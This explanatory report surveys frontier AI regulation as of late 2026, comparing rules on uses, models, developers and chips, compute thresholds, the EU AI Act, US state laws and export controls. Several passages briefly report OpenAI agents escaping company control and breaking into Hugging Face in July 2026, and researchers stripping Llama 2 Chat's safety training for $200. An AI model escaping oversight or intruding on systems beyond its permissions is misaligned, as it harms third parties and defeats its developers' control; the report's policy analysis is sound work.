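# Future regulation of AI: licensing, reporting and rules for computing hardware

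## What AI regulation covers today and where computing hardware comes in

AI regulation consists of the laws and official practices governments use to control how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Much of it deals with particular uses, such as software that screens job applicants. A newer part deals with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Building and running these models takes enormous computing power, or compute, which comes from specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Governments can therefore regulate frontier AI through rules for the chips and the data centres that house them, instead of or alongside rules for the models.

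### How a frontier model uses hardware

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (called weights or parameters) that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers set the weights through training. In the long first stage, pretraining, software feeds the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction, repeating this over trillions of words. In the next stage, post-training, developers use worked examples, human ratings and problems with checkable answers to make the model follow instructions and reason. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) identifies data, algorithms and computing power, or compute, as the three technical inputs to this process. Anyone who has a dataset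 or an algorithm can copy it at almost no cost, but compute requires machines that somebody has to manufacture, house and power.

The machines in question are AI chips, which are processors specialised for training or running AI models. Nvidia's H100 is the best known. A large training run needs thousands of them in one data centre, with connections fast enough for them to work as a single system. In 2022, high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of all high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. Some developers own their data centres, but most rent from a compute provider. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate that market outside China.

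The unit for counting compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for very large and very small quantities. In the EU's AI Act, which the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes, the term covers "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Training compute is a total, in FLOP. The speed of a chip is a rate, in FLOP per second. Policy writing often confuses the two, though they relate as distance does to speed:

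training compute = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × seconds of training

Several laws set compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which legal duties apply, at 10^23, 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. An H100 chip sustains about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second in real work, so 10,000 of them perform about 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At that rate, a training run of 10^23 FLOP takes seven hours, a run of 10^25 takes 29 days, and a run of 10^26 takes more than nine months. With 100,000 chips, the largest run would take 29 days. Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, because algorithmic efficiency improves, meaning that better methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations.

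After training, the developer runs the model for its users, which is called inference. A single answer takes little compute. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter for each word or word-fragment it produces, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 FLOP for an answer of a thousand fragments. Fifty billion such answers use as much compute as a training run of 10^25 FLOP, and a service that gives a billion answers a day reaches that total in fifty days. This is how inference could already account for most AI compute when Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024. More compute at inference can also make a model more capable. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite OpenAI's o1, a September 2024 model that reasons at length before it answers and does better on many tasks when it has more compute for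 reasoning. Other developers soon adopted the method.

### The harms that the rules aim at

Laws on frontier models concentrate on a few severe harms. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares American state bills with rules elsewhere. It finds that all the state bills cover cyberattacks, serious crimes that an AI system commits with little human involvement, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Biological weapons are a concern because a model could give a person with little training help that once required an expert. Most of the bills also cover loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and the developer cannot reliably stop it. The bills reserve "catastrophic" for events above set thresholds for deaths (more than 50 or 100, depending on the bill) and damage (more than $1 billion). The EU's list of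 harms is longer and includes large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

An incident in July 2026 combined two of these harms. AI agents from OpenAI, programs that carry out long computer tasks on their own, escaped the company's control and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has warned that such incidents often cross borders and are likely to recur (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The European Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed.

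### The rules in December 2026

The AI Act authorises the European Commission to request information from providers of general-purpose models and places duties on those providers. A provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. Under the Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. As a guide, the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce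 the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes the Commission's powers, which range from demanding information and access to models to imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office may have limited capacity to check the answers, as its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

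The 2026 delays to the Act concern uses of AI and do not affect the duties on general-purpose models. Sarah Pearce of the law firm K&L Gates describes the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July, as the first substantive change to the Act. It moves the duties on stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring, education and credit assessment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside medical devices, machinery and toys, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The Act also bans nine practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, including social scoring and, from December 2026, apps that produce sexual images of people without their consent.

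In the United States, the states have moved first, with California, New York and Illinois enacting laws on frontier AI developers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups these laws under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's S.B. 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main parts are published risk assessments and safety disclosures, incident reports and whistleblower protection, according to Center Forward (2026). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law that adds a yearly independent audit, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). None of the three laws requires developers to get permission before training or releasing a model.

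Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no bill with enough support to pass. The federal government instead checks models informally. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days with a frontier model before release, according to Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026). The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing", which NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* treats as its most important clause. But the administration has been stricter in practice, and later in June it pressured OpenAI into initially releasing its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI objected to making this the long-term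 default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration finished a framework for such checks in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had not published it, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which models it covers.

Export controls, which require government permission to send certain goods or technology abroad, are the rules that apply directly to hardware. In October 2022 the United States banned the sale of the most AI-relevant chips to Chinese organisations and restricted the equipment and software for making them. It updated the rules a year later and has changed them again since. According to Sastry and colleagues, the 2022 and 2023 controls targeted data-centre chips, not consumer products such as gaming chips. The government can use the same legal power to restrict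 access to AI models. On 12 June 2026, according to CSIS, it issued an export control directive that cut off access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, for people who were not US citizens.

### Rules on a use, a model, a developer or hardware

These laws regulate different things. As a hypothetical example, a company rents 10,000 AI chips from a cloud provider, trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP over about three months, and sells access to a bank, which uses the model to score loan applications.

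The bank's loan scoring is subject to rules on how AI is used. From December 2027, the AI Act will impose high-risk duties on credit assessment, whatever the size of the model. Those duties would not apply if the bank used the same model to draft newsletters instead. Other rules depend on the properties of the model itself. This model was trained with three times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the company has to notify the Commission and carry out the systemic-risk duties regardless of what the bank does.

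A rule on the developer applies to the company as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who favour this approach, suggest that it could cover any company whose yearly spending on AI research or on compute exceeds a set amount. The rule could then address matters that aren't specific to one model, such as how the company protects its secret methods or watches for sabotage by its own staff. A rule on hardware instead binds the chip maker, the exporter or the cloud provider. It can take effect earliest, because a company needs chips before it has a model to test. But a chip seller knows little about what the buyer will train, and even less about how a bank, for example, will later use the model.

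Actual laws mix these types, because whom a rule binds is separate from what triggers it. The American state laws bind developers, but CSIS finds that US bills often identify them by the training compute of their models, sometimes together with a test of revenue or compute cost. The compute threshold comes from a 2023 executive order, since revoked, which required reporting above 10^26 FLOP. The model in the invented case falls below that threshold but above the European one, so its training run would create duties under EU rules but none under a rule that used the American threshold.

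### The order of decisions

Policymakers designing a regime for frontier AI must first decide whether to regulate a use, a model, a developer or hardware, because the later choices depend on it. They then need a threshold that covers the dangerous cases without including every university laboratory. They must also decide what developers have to report, and whether cloud providers must verify their customers' identities and report some of them (a know-your-customer rule). If reports are not enough, the government can turn to licensing, which forbids an activity until a regulator approves it. Long experience with medicines, aircraft and cars shows how approval works and what its drawbacks are. To control hardware, a government must decide who may buy AI chips, how to find out where they end up, and whether to build controls into the chips, for instance by making them prove their location or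 slow down when a permit expires. If several countries agree on limits, each will want a way to check the others' data centres. Timing limits all of these choices, since a government can introduce a reporting form fairly quickly, while a new chip function may have to wait for the next generation of chips and then for buyers to replace the old ones.

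## Choosing what to regulate: uses, models, developers or hardware

To enforce a rule, a regulator must be able to see, measure and, if necessary, stop what the rule covers. It also needs enough staff for the number of people and companies involved, which differs enormously among the four possible targets. The research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), puts the users of OpenAI's products at around one billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies that develop frontier systems. The four targets compare broadly as follows.

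| Target | Can the regulator see it? | Can the regulator measure it? | Can the regulator stop it? | How many parties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | Seldom, unless someone complains | Poorly, because uses differ in kind | Mostly after the harm, through courts and fines | Potentially millions of people and businesses |
| Models | Only if the developer reports or releases them | Training compute yes, danger only in part | Before release, but not once the weights are public | Tens of organisations |
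| Developers | Yes, if they are large companies | Yes, by their spending | Yes, within the regulator's own jurisdiction | Five to ten in the United States |
| Hardware | Large data centres yes, the work inside them mostly no | Yes, by the number and type of chips | Yes, by blocking a sale or cutting off a customer | A few suppliers and large cloud companies |

### Rules on uses

Sastry and colleagues point out that governments in most industries concentrate on harmful uses of products, by banning the sale of goods that fail a specification or making the manufacturer pay for harm. Supporters of this approach for AI argue that it leaves developers free to experiment. It also places duties on whoever knows the stakes, such as a bank deciding on a loan, rather than on the model's developer, who usually doesn't know about the decision. And it applies equally to everyone who does the same thing.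 If an AI company used its own model to trade on financial markets, a use rule could cover that company and every other trader.

Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that rules on the uses of AI are as light as their supporters expect. They cite House Bill 1709, which Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and all business users except small ones to write a risk management plan and an impact assessment for AI systems whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to a job or to services such as banking. A "decision" included the small choices that lead up to a final one. An employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might therefore have had to write both documents, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Legislators in at least a dozen states have proposed similar bills. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect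 such paperwork to deter some companies from adopting AI, and to push the decision whether to adopt it up to senior management at others.

The example shows a problem with the bill's definition of a decision more than with use rules in general. A legislature can reserve the heavy duties for a short list of uses, as the EU does with credit assessment and hiring, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some use rules may be warranted. Their other objection is harder to answer. A tendency to deceive people, for instance, would probably arise during training, and the model's users would have little ability to detect or correct it, so it makes little sense to rely on them for protection against a system that might defraud them.

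Sastry and colleagues add that regulators could not find all the uses that matter. One copy of a model runs on a small amount of hardware, and the person running it may have stolen it. The harm also doesn't depend on how many people use the model, since a single user could obtain the design of a pathogen and pass it on to anyone. Some of the danger arises before there are any customers. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were OpenAI's own.

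### Rules on models

A rule on models places the duties on developers instead of users. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, was the most prominent American attempt. It would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP. Their developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. If they failed and such harm followed, the state's attorney general could have sued for damages.

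CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that training compute is an attractive basis for deciding which models to regulate because it correlates strongly with capability among models of one type and companies can measure it fairly easily. Training the most compute-intensive models also costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a compute threshold exempts small developers without a separate rule.

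Any fixed threshold becomes less accurate as algorithmic efficiency improves. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe other difficulties that even a perfect threshold would leave. Developers constantly change their models by training them further, combining several of them or surrounding them with new software, and the law would have to specify which changes make a new model. Harm can also come from two models used together, such as a capable agent that lacks information about dangerous biology and a weak model that can supply it. Some dangers, such as the theft of a company's secret methods, do not come from models at all.

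### Rules on developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company rather than the model. Their sample wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Legislators can follow company spending more easily than technical changes in models, and the group of leading companies changes more slowly than the models do. Nobody would have to decide whether a given change amounts to a new model. A covered company might have to disclose at regular intervals any major new capability or dangerous tendency it has found in the systems it is training, storing or running, and report major decisions between those disclosures.

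Supporters of regulating AI developers cite finance as a precedent. Regulators supervise banks because a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. The law can deal with drugs one by one, since what a maker does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes that drug more dangerous. A widely used AI system is more like a bank's product than a drug, because attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate it and the developer has to keep responding.

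A company could try to escape the rule by spreading its spending over several subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already deal with this in banking and labour law, where they can treat companies under common control as one, and it would be easy to spot with so few companies at the frontier. Smaller developers are a more serious gap. If models well behind the frontier became good enough to help people build biological weapons, a rule for the largest companies would miss many of the developers that mattered. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer to this.

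The value of a rule on developers also depends on the duties it contains. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave these open; they could range from simple disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear plants undergo. ARI, an American advocacy group, objects that no law yet requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. It adds that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own safety commitments, or worked around them, in the past two years. The US executive branch is now considering a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. An article in Lawfare treats industry capture as one of the main criticisms of this model. It proposes guarding against capture by carefully designing the body's governance and its relationship with a supervising agency, to which members could appeal before going to a federal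 court.

### The argument for hardware

A law regulating companies has little force over a developer in another country. That developer still needs chips, so hardware rules can reach it where the other rules can't. Sastry and colleagues argue that frontier models require large amounts of compute, and that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models. Governments have controlled the inputs to dangerous technologies before. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers the precursors of chemical weapons, and governments restrict the sale of nuclear materials.

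Compute is detectable partly because large amounts of it are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues give the example of an Amazon machine with 20,000 H100 chips. Each group of eight chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the machine draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and storage. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts across all its sites by the end of 2025, enough to power about 1.5 million American homes. Data centres on this scale need permits, power connections and buildings the size of several football fields.

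A government could still overlook a data centre built underground or inside another industrial plant. The larger problem is that finding a data centre does not reveal what runs there. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that power use alone cannot separate AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms. A training run is therefore much easier to hide than the data centre it runs in.

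Compute is also excludable. Two customers cannot use the same computing power at the same time, and whoever holds a chip can disconnect everyone else. Data and algorithms are not excludable, because anyone can copy them. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to the encryption algorithm RSA and failed. A provider that rents out chips can cut off a customer, much as web hosts shut down the servers of illegal drug markets. But Ansari notes that a customer turned away by one provider can split the work among several others, possibly in different countries.

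The argument's next premise is that compute can be measured. An inspector can count chips, unlike research talent, and each type of chip has a known speed, memory and connection rate. Measuring the compute that went into a particular model is harder than measuring a data centre, since only the developer and perhaps its cloud provider know the figure. Ansari writes that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on companies' own figures and have no independent technical means of checking them. Outsiders are also unsure how many chips there are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases its estimates on financial reports, company statements and press coverage, and the top of most of its ranges is about twice the bottom.

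### Who makes and owns the chips

The remaining premise is that only a few companies supply AI chips, so a government can deal with them directly. This is still true, though some stages of the supply chain are more concentrated than others. Chips designed by Nvidia provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, and those designed by Google and Amazon provide much of the rest, according to Epoch AI. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share above 90%, but they counted only graphics processors for data centres, which excludes the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves.

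Most chip designers pay another company to make their chips. TSMC of Taiwan had a record 72.5% of this contract manufacturing, counting all kinds of chips, in the second quarter of 2026, as Focus Taiwan reported in *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Its share of advanced chips has been higher, at about 90% in 2020 according to Sastry and colleagues, with Samsung making the rest. China's SMIC is narrowing the gap with Samsung in total revenue, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026).

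The narrowest point in the chip supply chain is lithography, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon. The most advanced chips depend on machines that use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only ASML of the Netherlands has developed commercial ones. Each contains more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. In *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, Low, Turner and Dean (2026) use ASML's history to estimate that China could produce such machines on a commercial scale in the late 2030s. A Chinese startup, Langdao Silex, recently unveiled a prototype EUV light source and promised a commercial version within three to five years. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) reports that the prototype falls far short of commercial requirements and that experts doubt China can develop a viable machine within a decade.

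Ownership of the finished chips has become more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone has about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute from such companies, so a regulator could learn about their largest training runs from a few suppliers.

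This concentration may not last, and hardware controls could themselves weaken it, because a country that cannot buy chips has a stronger reason to make its own. Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China, at least by the chips' rated speed, after official Nvidia exports paused. Ansari warns that the period in which a few manufacturers dominate, and hardware rules are therefore practical, is getting shorter. The effect on the world's total AI compute is small so far. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of it at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time, though Epoch AI's figure excludes smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

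### The case against hardware

Rules on hardware affect many people who do nothing dangerous. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same total speed. Google has about 5 million, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total near 20 million. The central estimates for the frontier laboratories of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI add up to 6.1 million. About 70% of capacity therefore serves other purposes, such as cloud customers' own projects. That share could shrink, since Epoch AI thinks the top developers may capture much more of the total within a few years. Sastry and colleagues would exempt consumer devices and small-scale computing, which would spare most customers, but a company running a very large, harmless project would still have to comply.

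Hardware also reveals little about how a model behaves. A chip receives a stream of elementary instructions, and it is hard to tell from these whether a model is learning to find tumours or to write malware. The amount of compute is also a poor guide to what a specialised model can do. AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, reached superhuman performance with fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed. If a specialised model of that size could help someone design a pathogen, a rule for large training runs would not cover it.

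A rule on hardware also cannot recall weights that a developer has already published. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety features of Llama 2 Chat, a Meta model with public weights, using one chip and $200. The altered model complied with the vast majority of harmful requests. Hardware still limits the scale of misuse, because a person with one chip cannot run thousands of copies. Sastry and colleagues suggest using compute that governments can control to protect society from harmful uses of compute outside their control.

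Central control over computing creates dangers. Records of who computes what would attract spies and could expose trade secrets, and a government could use its power over chips to suppress dissent or favour certain companies. The ability to shut chips off remotely would add a security risk. Sastry and colleagues describe these dangers at length, and disagree among themselves about which measures are desirable.

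The objections are decisive against replacing the other kinds of rules with hardware rules, but much weaker against using hardware rules to support them. In that supporting role, a cloud provider tells the regulator that a large training run is under way and who is paying for it. Rules on the model or the developer then determine what the developer has to test.

### An attack on a hospital under each rule

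The invented company described earlier trains its model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 rented chips from January to March and starts selling access in June. In September, a criminal with an ordinary subscription uses the model to find a weakness in a hospital's network and write a program that encrypts the patient records.

A hardware rule would have applied earliest. In January the cloud provider would have had to verify the company's identity and perhaps report the training run. The regulator would then have known that a large model was coming, but not how good it would be at breaking into networks. By September the rule would have done little to help spot the attack. If the model had 100 billion parameters and produced ten million word fragments for the criminal, at two operations per parameter per fragment, the job would have taken 2 × 10^18 FLOP, or less than an hour and a half on a single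 H100. No reporting threshold could pick out so small a job. Once investigators had traced the attack to the model, however, they could have asked the cloud provider to suspend the service.

A rule on developers would have applied all year if the company was large enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording sets the threshold at $1 billion a year in AI research spending. The training run costs about $52 million at an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip per hour, so the company would have no duties unless it spent another $950 million or so a year. If it did, it might have had to disclose in spring that its model could find software weaknesses. A stricter version could also have required it to watch for customers who exploit that ability, which would have given it a chance to close the criminal's account during the attack.

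The EU's systemic-risk duties apply to the company regardless of its size. They would have required it to test the model, reduce the risks (for example, by training the model to refuse such requests), and report the attack as a serious incident. S.B. 1047 would have required nothing of the company, because the model fell below the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

A rule on how AI is used would apply to the criminal, but it would add little, because breaking into a hospital's computers is already a crime in most countries, whatever the tool. The police could also act only once the attack had begun. A Texas-style impact assessment would not help, since a criminal would not write one. Better protection for the hospital's network would help whichever model the criminal used, and Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend investing heavily in such defences if dangerous capabilities spread widely.

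If the company instead publishes the weights in June, the criminal can remove the model's refusals and run it on a privately owned machine, where there is no account to close or cloud service to suspend. Only the company's actions before June could have prevented the attack, above all testing the model and deciding to withhold the weights.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a mixed design, which would place duties on the whole company once it has trained a single model using 10^26 FLOP or $100 million worth of compute. The invented company meets neither threshold, but the EU's rule covers it. The threshold the legislature chooses therefore determines whether the company would have had to test its model before the attack.

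## Setting the threshold that brings a model or developer under the rules

The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, while California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26. Neither number is a known boundary between safe and dangerous models. How developers count the operations affects which models fall between the two thresholds, and counting has become harder as training methods have changed.

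### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, because it has already chosen how many parameters the model will have and how much text to train it on. Software splits that text into tokens, which are words or word fragments. The usual approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Predicting a token takes two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so for these models the formula should count only the active parameters.

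Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than twice the EU's threshold and about a quarter of the American one. At the sustained speed used earlier, 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, 10,000 H100 chips would finish the run in 69 days.

The same total can be calculated from the hardware. One H100 performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day, so 10^26 FLOP takes 2.9 million chip-days, or three months on 32,000 chips. At the rent assumed earlier, $2.50 per chip per hour, this costs about $174 million, and 10^25 FLOP costs about $17 million. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give lower figures of $70 million and $7 million, partly because they assume a rent of $1.80, which they call rather optimistic. They point out that a cloud provider can check a customer's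 compute use without seeing the model's design or training data.

Deciding which operations to count toward the total is harder. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law review article, finds no agreed standard. Most published estimates cover only the final pretraining run, whereas the EU counts all computation that improves the model before release, including fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and generating artificial training data. California's vetoed S.B. 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

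Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining compute toward the threshold. When they wrote, fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so requiring a recount each time would be burdensome. They also advise the EU to write "operations" instead of "floating-point operations", because a training run could otherwise fall outside the law if chips used a different kind of arithmetic. The revoked American order in effect did this by including integer operations.

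### A first filter, or a false one

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter. They argue that more compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, that fewer errors tend to mean more capability, and that more capability tends to mean more risk. They accept that none of these links is reliable and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. But a regulator can know the figure before training starts, and a developer that cuts compute to stay under the threshold gets a worse model unless it also improves its methods.

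They therefore conclude that crossing the threshold should trigger notification and testing, and that the test results should then determine which safeguards the developer needs. The EU's law comes close to this, since the provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can try to show that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing such a risk. EU law similarly requires online platforms to assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users.

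Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so they cannot tell a legislature where to set the threshold. Hooker also shows that small models can outperform much larger ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

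That comparison is limited evidence because BLOOM came out in 2022 and Aya 23 in 2024, so the smaller model benefited from two more years of improvements in methods and data. Compute could still have been a good guide to differences among models released in the same year. But the example does show that a fixed threshold goes out of date. Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts each year to a percentile of newly released models, along with a risk index that combines several measures.

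Heim and Koessler also want regular updates, so the disagreement is over whether a crude threshold is good enough for deciding which models a regulator examines at all. That depends on how many dangerous models fall below the threshold, which grows as methods improve.

### How quickly a fixed line ages

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a statistical model to put the results of many tests on one scale, so they could compare AI models from different years that have no test in common. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that rate continues, the compute needed to match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today falls as follows, with chip rents held constant.

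| Years from now | Training compute needed | Cost of renting the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^26 FLOP | $174 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | $29 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | $4.8 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | $0.8 million |

The tenfold gap between the American and European thresholds equals only about 15 months of progress at this rate. Older estimates of the rate are lower. The law review article cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, so a tenfold gain takes two and a half years. CNAS, a Washington think tank, projected that the cost of training a model to a given capability would fall about a thousandfold in five years, or fourfold a year, partly because of cheaper hardware.

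Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise the threshold. As training gets cheaper, smaller developers cross it, which makes the rules more burdensome and supervision more expensive. Experience may also show that models above the threshold are harmless.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If the worry is a specific ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, the threshold has to fall as that ability comes to require less compute, and within a few years it would cover university laboratories. If the worry is that the newest models may have unknown dangers, the threshold should follow the largest or most capable models, which may mean raising it. Heim and Koessler think the EU's AI Act has this second purpose, because it defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. The Act instructs the Commission to amend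 the threshold as technology develops.

### Anthropic's figures and the proposal for 10^25

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, but on 4 December 2026 two of Anthropic's founders revealed part of theirs. Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them far less, and that these included models that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) on the same day. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it put no limits on its own research. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments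 and artificial data need so much of it, but he thinks the size of a single run is no longer a good measure of how capable the resulting model is.

backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that, according to a later clarification by McCandlish, the figures include reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and software rewards its successes. Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. That possibility matters because a single model above 10^26 FLOP would bring Anthropic under a law that binds any developer with such a model, whereas most of the company's 2026 releases would escape a law that applies its duties model by model.

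Anthropic supported the 10^26 threshold in S.B. 53 as a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers' models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish argues that the higher threshold alone misses capable models and left the July break-in at Hugging Face outside the rules. Anthropic expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most of its competitors, because it believes it trains models more efficiently. Outsiders cannot check whether it does while competitors keep their figures secret.

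David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, objected to the proposed 10^25 FLOP threshold on 30 November, a few days before the disclosures. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the rule would reach smaller firms and independent developers, who are less able to afford compliance than the large laboratories. The article puts leading models near 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold.

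The gap is less than tenfold for most Claude models of 2026, so 10^25 FLOP is much closer to the frontier than the objection assumes. The point about smaller firms is stronger, because a company can cross 10^25 FLOP with about $17 million of rented chips, and a yearly audit would burden it far more than Anthropic. The size of the burden depends on the duties, and a short notification would add little. Most of the firms Sacks has in mind would be exempt if the threshold also required the developer to be large, as Anthropic's recommendation apparently does.

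### How many models each line covers

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models each threshold will cover. Its median forecast for the end of 2026 is 77 models above 10^25 FLOP, including 24 above 10^26. For the end of 2028, the medians are 165 and 81, with a range of 103 to 306 for the lower threshold. If the EU AI Office's evaluation unit, which has 36 staff, examined all 165 models, it would have between four and five per person. Epoch AI similarly concludes from its own projections that a threshold must either rise over time or cover a large number of models.

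Anthropic's disclosures suggest that the forecast for the 10^26 threshold may be too high, since one of the leading developers has mostly stayed below it. The forecast could still be right, because other developers may use far more compute. The disclosures cast more doubt on the assumption that makes such a forecast useful, that the models above 10^26 are the ones a regulator most needs to see. If a leading company can advance the frontier below that threshold, a regulator could have an accurate list of 24 models and still miss several of the best.

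Kumar and Manning find that a threshold defined relative to the largest training run so far, such as one-tenth of it, would cover a fairly stable number of models each year, which would keep the regulator's workload steady. But the regulator would have to know the size of the largest run, and the rule would work badly if developers differed much in efficiency. If one company trained a model with 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^26 FLOP, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall below it.

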